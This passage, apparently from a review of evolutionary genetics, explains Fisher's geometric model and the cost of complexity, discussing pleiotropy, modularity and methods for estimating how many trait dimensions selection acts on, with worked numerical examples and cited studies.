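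Close to the optimum, changes are small enough for their effects to be roughly additive. Each selected trait then changes by the sum of many small influences, and such sums tend to be normally distributed. If the influences are random and numerous, their combined effect also tends to be similar in all directions.

Random matrix theory, which describes large tables of random numbers, shows how much the λs even out. If 1,000 underlying traits influence 10 selected traits with independent random weights, the λs of the ten axes mostly lie within about 20% of their average, and nₑ is about 9.9. With only 10 underlying traits, the λs differ far more, and nₑ is about 5.

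Martin's derivation leads either to Fisher's model with equal directions or to a version with one dominant direction, like the example with one λ of 10 and 99 of 0.1. The second version can arise, for example, if the underlying traits tend to push all the selected traits the same way.

This makes Fisher's assumptions less arbitrary, and it separates n from the number of parts. An organism could gain hundreds of enzymes without increasing n if selection still acted on the same ten outcomes. But the derivation applies only near the optimum, so a population far from it may encounter interactions that the approximation leaves out.

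### A network in which effects do not add

In *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks*, O'Brien, Holland and colleagues (2024) simulated a small network with such interactions. One gene switches on a second, whose product slows its own further production. Selection acts on the total amount of this product over a fixed period. Mutations change either how fast the cell makes the product or how fast it removes it.

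The effects of the two kinds of change do not simply add. Without the feedback, for example, the product would settle at a level equal to the production rate divided by the removal rate. One extra unit of production would then raise the level by 1 if the removal rate were 1, but by only 0.5 if it were 2. The same mutation therefore has different effects in different organisms, which the standard form of Fisher's model rules out.

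O'Brien and colleagues compared populations that had this network with populations in which mutations added directly to the trait. After a sudden change in the optimum, both kinds of population had fewer large beneficial mutations than the exponential distribution predicts, so the network is not needed to explain the shortage. Any single optimum limits the benefit of a mutation, because no mutation can raise fitness above its value at the optimum.

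The network did affect the distribution of all mutations, which had two peaks and included many harmful ones. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to the cost of complexity, in which links among traits constrain adaptation. But they modelled only one selected trait and used the same two rates throughout, so their simulations do not show how the speed of adaptation changes with n.

Their network also had only two genetic locations where mutations could change the rates. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* notes that the standard additive approximation is robust when many such locations each have a small effect. Interactions like those in the simulations probably matter most when a trait depends on a few genes or mutations have large effects.

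## Mutations that affect only some traits

Most of the calculations so far assume universal pleiotropy, in which every mutation changes every trait. A mutation has *restricted pleiotropy* if it changes only some traits. Pleiotropy is *modular* if the traits form groups and each mutation mainly affects traits within one group. A bird's beak might form one group and its feet another. A mutation could then improve the beak without spoiling the feet, but in Orr's model this removes only part of the cost of complexity.

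### Ten blocks of ten traits

Suppose an organism has 100 traits in ten blocks of ten, and each mutation affects one block, chosen at random. As in the earlier comparison, the organism starts at distance 1 from the optimum and its mutations have length 0.2. The result depends on whether that distance lies in one block or is spread across all ten.

| Organism | Location of the error | Chance that a mutation helps | Chance that a helpful mutation becomes fixed | Average gain of a fixed mutation | Progress per million mutations |
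|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 traits, universal pleiotropy | All traits | 0.38 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 2,350 |
| 100 traits, universal pleiotropy | All traits | 0.16 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 60 |
| 100 traits in ten blocks | One block | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 235 |
| 100 traits in ten blocks | All blocks equally | 0.16 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 60 |

The error might lie in one block if a new food makes a bird's beak unsuitable while the rest of its body still works well. Nine mutations in ten then fall in blocks that are already at their best values, where they can only do harm. The remaining one has the same chance of fixation and the same gain as a mutation in an organism with ten traits. Because only one mutation in ten is in the right block, adaptation is a tenth as fast as in the ten-trait organism, but still about four times as fast as with universal pleiotropy.

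A short calculation shows which part of the cost has gone. If each mutation affects m of the n traits, it hits the right block with probability m/n. Multiplying this by Orr's rate for an organism with m traits gives

dz/dt = −(2r²/n) M(r√m/(2z)) z per mutation.

The block size m cancels out of the first factor, so the 1/n in Orr's formula remains. Modularity increases only M, which accounts for the loss from sideways movement. If mutations are very short, M is already close to its maximum of one half, and modularity makes almost no difference. Modularity matters more when mutations are longer. With a length of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the modular organism adapts about 28 times as fast as the one with universal pleiotropy.

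Modularity brings no advantage when every block has the same error. Each block is then 0.32 from its best values, and a mutation typically moves its block 0.063 towards them, compared with the 0.02 that a mutation moves the whole organism under universal pleiotropy. But the other nine blocks do not improve, so the overall distance falls by only about 0.02, and sideways movement reduces that gain. Even correcting one block perfectly would reduce the overall distance only from 1 to 0.95 and raise fitness from 0.61 to 0.64. A step of 0.2 is also long relative to a distance of 0.32, so a mutation is no more likely to help than under universal pleiotropy.

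The block calculation suggests why Welch and Waxman found only a limited reduction in the cost when they studied modular pleiotropy. A mutation that affects fewer traits has fewer side effects, but the traits it doesn't affect still need mutations of their own.

Confining each mutation to one block of traits reduces the slowdown from complexity more when mutations have the best length for the organism's situation. With mutations of that length, and only one block away from its optimum, going from ten traits to a hundred slows adaptation tenfold instead of a hundredfold, provided the blocks stay the same size. Adaptation therefore slows less in organisms that grow more complex by adding blocks than in those whose blocks also get larger.

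Lourenço, Galtier and Glémin (2011) treated phenotypic complexity and pleiotropy as separate parameters of Fisher's model. The two have different effects. The drift load, for example, depends on complexity but not on pleiotropy.

### How many traits a mutation affects

Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008) used trait mapping to measure pleiotropy in the mouse skeleton in *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'*. They crossed mice from lines selected for large and small bodies and counted how many of 70 skeletal traits each locus affected. Wang and colleagues instead used data on yeast, nematodes and mice in which researchers had disabled one gene at a time. Zhang (2023) summarizes both sets of results in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*.

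| Organism and traits | Number of traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse skeleton (mapped loci) | 70 | 6 |
| Yeast cell shape (disabled genes) | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast growth in different environments (disabled genes) | 22 | 2 |
| Nematode early embryo (disabled genes) | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse body form and physiology (disabled genes) | 308 | 6 |

In each case, most loci or genes affected few traits, and a few affected many. The links between genes and traits in the 2010 data were also far more modular than random links would be.

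Disabling a gene removes all its functions, whereas an ordinary mutation may impair only one of them. The figures for disabled genes could therefore overestimate the pleiotropy of the mutations that natural selection usually acts on. Mapping can also overestimate pleiotropy, because one mapped region may contain several genes that affect different traits.

These measurements contradict strict universal pleiotropy, but they don't rule out a cost of complexity. Zhang points out that if mutations affect the same fraction of traits in simple and complex species, Orr's formula still predicts a cost, though a smaller one.

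### Larger effects from more pleiotropic genes

Both studies also found that genes affecting more traits had larger effects on each of them. This relationship is often written as

T = a·mᵇ,

where T is the total length of the mutation, m is the number of traits it affects, and a and b are constants. Orr's assumption of a constant total length corresponds to b = 0. If the change per trait is constant, b is 0.5. An estimate above 0.5 means that the change per trait rises with the number of traits affected. Wang and colleagues estimated b at 0.60 for yeast cell shape, and Zhang cites an estimate of 0.72 for the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. With b = 0.60, a mutation that affects a hundred traits changes each of them about 26% more than one that affects ten.

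That small difference changes the prediction. If every mutation affects all n traits, as in Orr's model, but its length grows as nᵇ, the factor r²/n in Orr's formula is proportional to n²ᵇ⁻¹. This factor falls as n grows if b is below 0.5, stays constant if b is 0.5, and rises if b is above 0.5. The other factor, M(x), always falls as n grows, because longer mutations in more dimensions have a larger scaled size.

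The following table shows speeds relative to that of an organism with ten traits. All the organisms are at distance 1 from the optimum, and a mutation in the ten-trait organism typically changes each trait by 0.002.

| Value of b | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.09 |

With b = 0.6, adaptation first speeds up as traits are added, then slows down. Wang and colleagues concluded from such a curve that adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of complexity. They also found that this optimal complexity is highest when b is between 0.56 and 0.79, a range that includes the estimates for yeast and *Arabidopsis*. If b is barely above 0.5, longer mutations bring little benefit, while if it is much higher, mutations soon become so long as traits are added that most of them overshoot.

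The position of the optimum is less certain than its existence. In the table's example, adaptation is fastest with about 90 traits, but if mutations in the ten-trait organism changed each trait by 0.02 instead of 0.002, the optimum would be about 11. An organism's ideal complexity therefore depends on the size of its mutations as well as on b.

Researchers estimated b by comparing genes within one species, but the prediction is about whole organisms with different numbers of traits. Even if genes that affect more traits have larger effects per trait in both mice and yeast, mutations need not be larger in mice than in yeast. The curve also assumes that a mutation affects every trait under selection. If it affects only one block, the other traits still need separate mutations to improve.

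### Several mutations in one region

Hermisson and McGregor (2008) disputed the mouse estimate in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*. They argued that some of the mapped regions probably contained more than one mutation, which could make the effect per trait appear to grow with pleiotropy.

Suppose that two mutations in the same region each change 20 traits by one unit, and that they change 12 of the same traits in the same direction. Together they affect 28 traits, changing the 12 shared traits by two units and the other 16 by one. By the Pythagorean theorem, the total effect is √(16 + 12 × 4) = 8 units. A single mutation that changed 28 traits by one unit each would have a total effect of only 5.3. The region therefore looks like a single mutation with unusually large effects on each trait, even though each of the two mutations changes its traits by only one unit.

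In their reply, Wagner and colleagues accepted that their data could not exclude this. They calculated that the four most pleiotropic regions, which affected 26 to 30 traits each, would have to contain pairs of mutations that each affected about 19 traits. This seemed unlikely, since most of the other regions affected far fewer. Still, they agreed that a constant effect per trait was a reasonable assumption for now. Both sides rejected Orr's assumption of a constant total effect as a description of the mouse data.

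The yeast estimate avoids this problem because each strain lacked a single known gene, but it is open to a different objection about how researchers count affected traits.

### Weak effects and the counting of traits

Researchers count a trait as affected by a mutation only if the change is large enough to distinguish from measurement error. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012), by William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang, analysed models in which every locus affects every trait by a variable amount. These models gave results similar to those from experiments, including the apparent modularity. Hill and Zhang concluded that claims about how pleiotropy limits adaptation were not robust.

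A detection threshold can also make the effect per trait appear to grow with pleiotropy. For example, two genes might both affect all 279 yeast traits, with normally distributed effects that have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the first gene and 2 for the second. If an experiment detects only effects larger than 2, the first gene will appear to affect about 13 traits and the second about 89. The detected effects of the second gene will also be about 30% larger on average. Fitting T = a·mᵇ to the detected effects of these two genes gives b ≈ 0.65, close to the published estimate for yeast. A value above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that pleiotropy itself makes effects larger, though this example doesn't prove that the published estimate is an artefact.

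Yeast genes do differ in this way. Zhang reports that for most genes, the effects of disabling the gene were roughly normally distributed across the 279 traits, and that genes with wider distributions had a larger number of statistically significant effects. He suggests using the width to measure pleiotropy, since it should depend less on the experiment's sensitivity than that number does.

Zhang, who took part in the 2010 study, answers the broader objection by arguing that universal pleiotropy is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always blame a missing effect on a lack of statistical power. That is a fair criticism of the claim that every mutation affects every trait at least slightly. But it doesn't show that undetected effects are unimportant, and Zhang's own figures suggest that some could matter. In a species with an effective population size of a million, if a 1% change in a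 trait would alter fitness by 0.1%, selection can act on a 0.001% change, which almost no experiment could detect.

The speed of adaptation depends more on the size of the weak effects than on whether they are exactly zero. If a mutation has a length of 0.2 across ten strongly affected traits and also changes 90 others by 0.001 each, the weak effects add only about 0.2% to its squared length, and so to the loss from sideways movement. Weak effects of 0.02 each would add 90%. Universal pleiotropy with very unequal effects can therefore have almost the same consequences as restricted pleiotropy, and an experiment that misses small effects may still describe the main ones correctly.

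Researchers also disagree about which traits to count separately, such as the lengths of the left arm and the left leg. To address this, Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, measured genetically identical yeast cells. If two traits vary together among such cells, they are linked even without genetic differences, as a cell's circumference and area must be. A mutation that changes both may be changing only one dimension of Fisher's model.

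Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also crossed a yeast strain from a wine barrel with one from soil near an oak tree and examined 167 features of cell shape in 374 of the offspring. The median locus affected five features, though one affected 73. They did not treat the low median as proof of modularity, because it depends on the detection threshold. They also found that correlations between traits often changed with drug treatment, genetic background and the stage of cell division. A mutation may therefore affect few traits in any one setting but many across all the settings in which the organism lives.

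The number of traits a gene appears to affect can depend heavily on which traits are counted. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, compared four databases covering humans and mice. In a catalogue of the symptoms of human genetic disorders, the median gene was associated with 11 kinds of trait, and about 6% of genes were associated with only one. In two large studies of common variation among people, the medians were 1 and 2, and 41% to 60% of genes were associated with only one group of related traits.

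The number of traits per gene correlated modestly between the human disorders and mice (0.26), but not significantly between the human disorders and common human variation. The figures therefore can't give one general value for human pleiotropy. But all four networks of genes and traits were more modular than random ones, so the 2010 finding of modularity does not depend on a single kind of data.

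### Measuring side effects through fitness

Researchers can avoid counting traits by measuring how much the side effects of adaptation reduce fitness. Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues did this in *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects* (2022), using populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* that had evolved in a hot laboratory environment for 110 generations. The populations had reached similar traits through partly different sets of genes, so the side effects should also have differed between populations.

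The researchers mixed pairs of populations in a ratio of 15 to 85 and let them evolve for another 29 generations. They assumed that harmful side effects are at least partly recessive, so a normal copy of the gene can mask them. If a gene variant comes only from the smaller group, about 85% of its copies will be in flies that also carry the other version, compared with about 15% for a variant that comes only from the larger group. The side effects of variants from the smaller group should therefore be masked more often, and these variants should become more common.

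This happened in all the mixtures and was stronger when the two populations had diverged more. The changes were spread across the genome, which suggests that many loci each reduced fitness slightly. The estimated reduction in fitness was much smaller than the advantage the variants had brought during adaptation. Christodoulaki and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, because the experiment could not detect side effects that the populations shared.

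The result favours widespread but weak pleiotropy over both extreme views. This evidence is less direct than measurements of individual mutations, because the researchers could not identify the variants that selection had acted on. Harmful recessive variants near the selected ones could produce a similar pattern.

### Networks that evolve restricted pleiotropy

Orr's model fixes the number of traits and the pleiotropy of mutations in advance. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Hervé Le Nagard, Lin Chao and Olivier Tenaillon let both evolve. They simulated small neural networks, which are chains of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Each network received 100 different input values, one at a time, and its fitness depended on how closely its outputs matched a target curve. The target curves ranged in difficulty from one bend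 to seven. Each mutation changed the strength of one connection or the setting of one unit.

The researchers treated the 100 outputs as traits and measured complexity with the same kind of formula as effective dimensionality. They also estimated it from the drift load. By both measures, complexity depended more on the difficulty of the curve than on the size of the network. For the simplest curve, going from 4 units to 19 gave a network about 15 times as many adjustable values but did not increase its complexity. Larger networks matched the hardest curve better, averaging 96% fitness compared with 74%, even excluding networks that had failed almost completely.

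Mutations in the simplest networks changed nearly all the outputs, while those in more complex networks affected different subsets. The correlation between complexity and average pleiotropy was −0.75. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of complexity, since outputs can vary independently only if different mutations affect them differently. But lower pleiotropy also accompanied better adaptation. In one set of simulations, networks exceeded 40% of maximum fitness only after their complexity rose above 2.2 and their mutations affected the equivalent of fewer than 45 outputs. A network whose mutations all shift the whole curve cannot adjust one part without changing the rest.

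However, when networks that had adapted to the hardest curve had to match one with three bends, their complexity gradually fell to the level typical of that task. Le Nagard and colleagues attribute this to the cost of complexity, in particular the larger drift load that comes with more independent traits. That explanation is incomplete, because they also found that complexity did not depend on population size. The drift load shrinks in larger populations, so if it alone held complexity down, larger populations should have evolved more complex networks.

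## Estimating how many dimensions selection acts on

Le Nagard and colleagues could calculate the complexity of their networks because they had every output of every mutant. Tenaillon describes the ideal equivalent for a living organism as measuring all the traits of thousands of genotypes and counting the independent directions in which they vary. That is not yet practical, so biologists look for the number of dimensions, n, at which Fisher's model would produce the fitness effects they have measured. Their estimates range from 0.5 to 45, and two studies of *E. coli* alone differ by a factor of three.

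### How the spread of losses depends on n

For an organism at its optimum, with a bell-shaped fitness function and n equal traits, the loss in log fitness from a mutation is half the sum of n squared normal changes, each with variance λ. Such losses follow a gamma distribution with shape n/2 and scale λ, as Martin and Lenormand (2015), in *The fitness effect of mutations across environments*, note. Its mean is nλ/2 and its variance is nλ²/2. Dividing the squared mean by the variance removes λ, which leaves

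n = 2 × mean² / variance.

With one trait, the fitness lost to a mutation depends on a single random number, which is often close to zero and occasionally large. With a hundred traits, large and small changes average out, so nearly all mutations do about the same harm.

| n | Standard deviation of the loss, relative to its mean | Mutations that do less than a tenth of the average harm |
|---|---|---|
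| 0.5 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.14 | practically none |

(Half a trait has no literal meaning, but the formula still defines a distribution.)

Suppose a geneticist measures 100 random mutations and finds an average fitness loss of 2% with a standard deviation of 1%. The estimate is 2 × 2²/1² = 8 traits. If one of the 100 had instead damaged an essential gene and reduced fitness by 20%, with the other 99 unchanged, the average loss would rise only to 2.18%, but the standard deviation would double to 2.05% and the estimate would fall to 2.3. A second such mutation would lower it to 1.5.

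Measurement error also lowers the estimate, because it adds to the variance without changing the mean. If each of the original measurements had a random error of 1%, the geneticist would find four traits instead of eight. Real data are also harder to interpret because many come from mutation-accumulation experiments, in which each line has collected an unknown number of mutations, and because lethal mutations usually disappear before anyone can measure them.

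### Why the estimates are so low

Tenaillon reports that this method gives about 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. For the yeast figure he cites a 2013 study of mutations in a single gene, *hsp90*, so it may not represent yeast as a whole. His review prints the formula upside down, as variance over squared mean, but the version above follows from the moments he gives elsewhere in the review. Only that version agrees with the 2006 survey by Martin and Lenormand, in which the effects of mutations were less variable and less skewed in higher organisms.

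Martin and Lenormand attributed the low estimates to inequality among the directions in trait space. This cannot explain the bacterial estimate, which is below one, because the effective number of traits is always at least one. At least one other assumption of the model must be wrong for bacteria.

The estimate may be low because the formula assumes that every mutation's changes come from the same distribution. Suppose an organism has 100 equal traits, but λ varies among mutations with a standard deviation equal to its mean, so some mutations are much larger than others. The formula then gives 1.9 traits. With a thousand traits it gives 2.0, so the estimate is almost useless for inferring n. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, the estimate could not exceed 0.5 for any number of traits.

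Restricted pleiotropy has a similar effect. If 100 traits form ten blocks of ten and each mutation changes one block, every loss is a sum of ten squares, and the formula gives 10. Tenaillon therefore suggests reading these estimates as a measure of how many traits a mutation affects, not of n.

### Organisms that are not at their optimum

Away from the optimum, some mutations help. The average effect of a mutation on log fitness stays at −nλ/2, because movements towards and away from the optimum cancel, but those movements increase the variance to

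nλ²/2 + 2λs₀,

where s₀ is how far the organism's log fitness lies below the maximum. Anyone who ignores s₀ will take a badly adapted organism for a simple one. Martin and Lenormand (2015) illustrated the change in the distribution by simulating a million mutants of an organism with six traits and an average loss of 5%, at three distances from the optimum. The table applies the simple formula to their three cases.

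| Shortfall in log fitness s₀ | Mutations that help | Standard deviation of effects | Estimate of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.9% | 6 |
| 0.025 | 7% | 4.1% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 9.6% | 0.5 |

The correct n is the estimate multiplied by 1 + 2s₀/s̄, where s̄ is the average loss. Martin and Lenormand suggest finding s₀ by letting a population evolve in the same environment for a long time and measuring how much fitness it gains. A small genetic difference can also matter. Tenaillon cites work in which two versions of the enzyme TEM-1 that differed by one stabilizing mutation had very different distributions of mutational effects.

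The sizes of helpful mutations can also be used to estimate the number of dimensions, n. If mutations are long compared with the distance to the optimum, the helpful ones are spread almost evenly throughout the sphere of better phenotypes. In many dimensions, most of a sphere's volume lies close to its surface, so most gains are small. The average gain is a fraction 2/(n + 2) of s₀, which is one half with two traits and one fourteenth with 26.

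Estimates based on helpful or compensatory mutations are higher than those based on all mutations. Tenaillon lists about 3 dimensions for the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and 9 and 26 for *E. coli*. Drift can bias these estimates by removing many small improvements before anyone can find them. Among mutations that reach fixation, the average gain is 4/(n + 4) of s₀, where n is the number of dimensions. A researcher who treated these mutations as a random sample of all helpful mutations would estimate exactly half the true n.

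### What pairs of mutations add

*Epistasis* is the difference between the effect of two mutations together on log fitness and the sum of their separate effects. In Fisher's model with a bell-shaped fitness function, it equals minus the sum, over all traits, of the product of the two mutations' changes to each trait. Beak length therefore contributes negative epistasis if both mutations lengthen the beak, and positive epistasis if one lengthens it and the other shortens it. Over random pairs of mutations, epistasis has a mean of zero and a variance of nλ².

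In 2007, Martin, Elena and Lenormand showed that the distribution of epistasis can be predicted from the effects of single mutations. Its variance should be twice the variance of single effects at the optimum, and Tenaillon reports that two data sets supported this. Combining the variance of epistasis with the average loss gives another estimate:

n = 4 × mean loss² / variance of epistasis.

For the geneticist with an average loss of 2%, epistasis with a standard deviation of 1.4% would again mean eight traits.

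This formula has two advantages over the one for single mutations. It does not require a value for s₀, because neither the average loss nor the variance of epistasis depends on the distance to the optimum. Variation in mutation length also does not bias the estimate, provided the lengths of the two mutations in a pair are independent. The estimate for an organism with 100 equal traits is then 100, even if some mutations are far longer than others.

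The disadvantage is noise, because each value of epistasis combines the fitness of a double mutant, two single mutants and their ancestor. If the ancestor's fitness is known precisely and each of the other three has an error of 1%, the estimate falls from 8 to 3.2, compared with 4 for single mutations.

The agreement with the two data sets also suggests why the estimates from single mutations are low. Variation in mutation length or restricted pleiotropy would make single effects more variable than expected from epistasis, so the variance of epistasis would be less than twice that of single effects. A ratio of two therefore suggests that unequal directions cause the low estimates. This evidence is limited because measurement error inflates the variance of epistasis more than that of single effects, so the true ratio could be below two.

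### Small sets of genotypes

Some researchers have built every combination of four or five beneficial mutations (16 or 32 genotypes) and measured the fitness of each. In *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model*, François Blanquart and three colleagues examined what such sets can reveal by simulating adaptive walks and combining the mutations that became fixed. Sets from walks under identical conditions differed greatly in their epistasis and in how many routes selection could follow from one genotype to another. Tenaillon concludes that an experimental set of this size reveals little about the wider landscape.

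Five mutations form only ten pairs. Even with perfect measurements, a variance calculated from ten independent, normally distributed values has a standard error of about 45%, and the estimate of n is at least as uncertain. Beneficial mutations are also unrepresentative because they tend to point towards the optimum, and so in similar directions, which makes their epistasis negative on average.

Blanquart and Thomas Bataillon allowed for this in *Epistasis and the structure of fitness landscapes* (2015). They simulated many sets of genotypes, drawing n, mutation size, maximum fitness and the curvature of the peak at random. In each case they chose the simulated mutations the way the experimenters had, whether at random, separately for their benefit, or one after another in the same lineage. According to Hwang, Park and Krug in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2017), comparing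 such simulations with several experiments raised doubts about how widely trait-based models apply.

Fisher's trait space has only one optimum, but a landscape of genotypes can have several peaks even with a single trait. A rugged landscape, meaning one with many separate peaks, therefore does not by itself show that an organism is complex. A genotype is a peak if adding or removing any one mutation in the set being studied makes it less fit. Suppose a bird's beak is 1 mm too short and two mutations each add 0.8 mm. Either mutation alone leaves the beak 0.2 mm too short, but both together make it 0.6 mm too long, so each single mutant is a peak.

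Something similar happens in bacteria. Tenaillon describes mutations that reduced the activity of a costly foreign gene. Each mutation raised fitness on its own, but together they reduced the gene's activity too far.

Hwang and colleagues calculated how often two random mutations interact so strongly that one changes whether the other is beneficial or harmful. Such interactions become rarer as n rises. If the change per trait and the scaled mutation size x stay the same, the effects of single mutations grow in proportion to n, but the typical interaction between two mutations grows only as √n, because two random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

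They also calculated the number of peaks, which grows exponentially with the number of mutations in the set. If the number of traits, n, is fixed and there are very many mutations, the number of peaks grows at practically the same rate as with one trait. If the number of traits rises along with the number of mutations, extra traits can make the landscape more or less rugged, depending on the conditions.

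The ruggedness of a fitness landscape also depends on how far the organism starts from the optimum. In a random set of mutations, about half move the organism toward the optimum, each by about 0.8 of the typical change per trait. With 100 mutations and a typical change of 0.1, these movements add up to about 4 units. An organism closer than that can approach the optimum through many combinations of mutations. One much further away cannot get close, and its mutations have nearly additive effects. A simple organism near its optimum may therefore have a more rugged landscape than a complex organism far from its own.

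### Fitness in many environments

All the methods described so far compare mutants in one environment. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* (Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov, 2020) compared 292 yeast mutants across 45 environments. The mutants had evolved with limited glucose, and each typically carried one beneficial mutation. The researchers competed them against their ancestor and tracked them with DNA barcodes.

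They then looked for the smallest number of hidden traits that could explain the results. In their model, the fitness of mutant i in environment j is

pᵢ₁e₁ⱼ + pᵢ₂e₂ⱼ + … + pᵢₖeₖⱼ,

where each p is the mutant's effect on a hidden trait and each e is that trait's importance in the environment. The method, singular value decomposition, finds the values of p and e that leave the least variation unexplained for a given number of traits k.

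Eight hidden traits were distinguishable from measurement noise in the 25 environments most similar to the original one. The first explained 95% of the variation and amounted to each mutant's average fitness. The formula for effective dimensionality, which weights each trait by the variation it explains, gives an effective number of only about 1.1.

The smallest hidden traits were important in other environments. Kinsler and colleagues used all eight hidden traits to predict the fitness of mutants they had left out when building the model, in the 20 environments that differed more strongly from the one the mutants evolved in. The three smallest traits had added only 1.1% to the variation in fitness explained in similar environments. When the cells were transferred to fresh medium every six days instead of every two, including these three traits raised the variation explained from 25% to 46%.

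Mutations that disable the gene *IRA1*, for example, gave the largest benefit in the original environment, apparently because the cells no longer switch to storing carbohydrates when glucose runs low and so get a head start when it returns. The same mutations were severely harmful in salty medium. Kinsler and colleagues expect the true number of relevant traits to be much larger than eight, because the number they could detect depended on how precise their measurements were and how many environments they used.

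In Fisher's model, the choice of environments limits how many dimensions the data can reveal. Suppose environments differ only in the position of the optimum, as Martin and Lenormand (2015) assume. A mutation's effect in each environment is then its movement towards that environment's optimum, multiplied by the distance to the optimum, minus half the mutation's squared length. The squared length is the same in every environment. If the tested environments shift the optimum in only three independent directions, the data can contain at most four hidden traits, however many the organism really has. Three correspond to the shifts, and the fourth is the part of each mutation's effect that all the environments share.

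Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, tested whether more traits matter once mutants leave the environment they evolved in. They used about 4,000 yeast mutants and three base environments: transfer every day, transfer every two days, and transfer every two days in salty medium. They made nearly the same set of small changes to each base, such as raising or lowering the temperature by two degrees, slightly raising or lowering the glucose level, or adding a low dose of a drug. They subtracted each mutant's fitness in the base environment before the analysis, so their dimension counts exclude the shared effect that dominated the 2020 results.

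Mutants that had evolved with two-day transfers showed four hidden traits when tested in that environment, three when tested with one-day transfers, and three or four when tested in salt. Other groups of mutants gave similar results, so testing mutants outside the environment they evolved in did not reveal more dimensions. But some of the dimensions were different, and the traits inferred in one base environment predicted fitness less well in the others. One trait that contributed little with one-day transfers explained nearly 20% of the variation in salt. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a few functions limit fitness in each environment, much as a shortage of one nutrient can limit growth while the others are plentiful. Changes to other functions then have little effect on fitness until the environment changes.

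In their commentary *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx (2026) emphasize that growth in other environments was fairly predictable because the mutations affected only a few hidden traits. It is uncertain how far this applies beyond the experiment. All three base environments were laboratory media with limited glucose, and several of the small changes made to them were similar. Most of the mutants had either doubled their genome or altered a signalling pathway, and all had large fitness benefits. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that random mutations or a wider range of environments might reveal more dimensions.

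### Why the methods disagree

Tenaillon compares the problem to effective population size, whose definition also depends on whether one studies neutral, harmful or beneficial mutations. The methods would give different estimates even with perfect data. The table shows the estimate each would give for four imaginary organisms with 100 traits, if fitness follows the bell curve. In the second, λ varies among mutations with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The last is the earlier example of one trait with a λ of 10 and 99 with a λ of 0.1.

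| Measurement | Equal traits | Equal traits, mutations of very unequal length | Ten blocks of ten traits | One strong trait, 99 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of losses at the optimum | 100 | 1.9 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Spread of epistasis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Drift load | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fitness in environments that shift the optimum in three directions | at most 4 | at most 4 | at most 4 | at most 4 |

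Only the drift load reflects all 100 traits in every case. This may partly explain why the virus experiments in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* gave estimates of 10 and 45 dimensions, well above the 0.5 for bacteria, although viruses are much simpler.

### Whether a low estimate removes the cost of complexity

A low estimate is compatible with a very large number of traits. If the 99 weak traits of the last organism in the table were replaced with 9,900 traits, each with a hundredth of the λ, its effective number would rise only from 3.92 to 3.96. No experiment could distinguish the two organisms by the spread of losses, although one has about a hundred times as many traits.

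Masking by strong traits does not fully explain the low estimates. If every mutation also disturbed thousands of weak traits, none would be nearly harmless, but in the distributions that give estimates of 1 or less, at least a quarter of mutations do less than a tenth of the average harm. Tenaillon infers that either organisms have few dimensions or universal pleiotropy is wrong. The measurements of yeast and mouse genes support the second possibility. In that case, mutations have fewer side effects, but improvements to the right traits are still rare, so the 1/n in Orr's formula remains.

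The yeast experiments offer better support for a small cost of complexity. If only a few functions limit fitness at any one time, and mutations often improve them, selection can correct the most serious faults of a complex organism about as fast as those of a simple one. That seems to have happened in these populations. But the mutants were those that succeeded early in evolution experiments, when large improvements were still available. They provide little evidence about how fast a population corrects the many smaller faults that remain, which is when a large n would slow adaptation most.

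## Whether complex species and genes adapt more slowly

The yeast experiments followed a single kind of organism, but to test the cost of complexity, biologists have to compare species or genes that differ in complexity. Most of the evidence comes from DNA sequences of natural populations.

### Two opposed predictions

In Fisher's model, the more complex of two organisms has fewer beneficial mutations if both are equally far from their optimum and have mutations of the same length. But complex organisms often have small populations. Drift keeps a small population further from its optimum, where more mutations help, so a mammal could have more beneficial mutations than a fly.

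The two effects can cancel. With the bell-shaped fitness function and one copy of each gene, drift holds a population of N individuals about √(n/(2N)) from its optimum. Substituting this distance for z in Fisher's scaled mutation size gives

x = r√(N/2).

The fraction of mutations that are beneficial does not depend on the number of traits. A mutation can go wrong in more ways in a more complex organism, but the organism is also further from its optimum, which exactly compensates. With mutations of length 0.02, about 33% are beneficial in a population of 1,000, 8% in a population of 10,000 and four in a million in a population of 100,000. Complexity makes beneficial mutations rarer mainly after a change in the environment has moved the optimum, or if mutations are longer in complex organisms.

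At this equilibrium, beneficial mutations only repair the damage that drift has done. Latrille, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals*, separate such repairs from responses to a changed environment. Most other studies count both as adaptation.

### Reading selection from DNA

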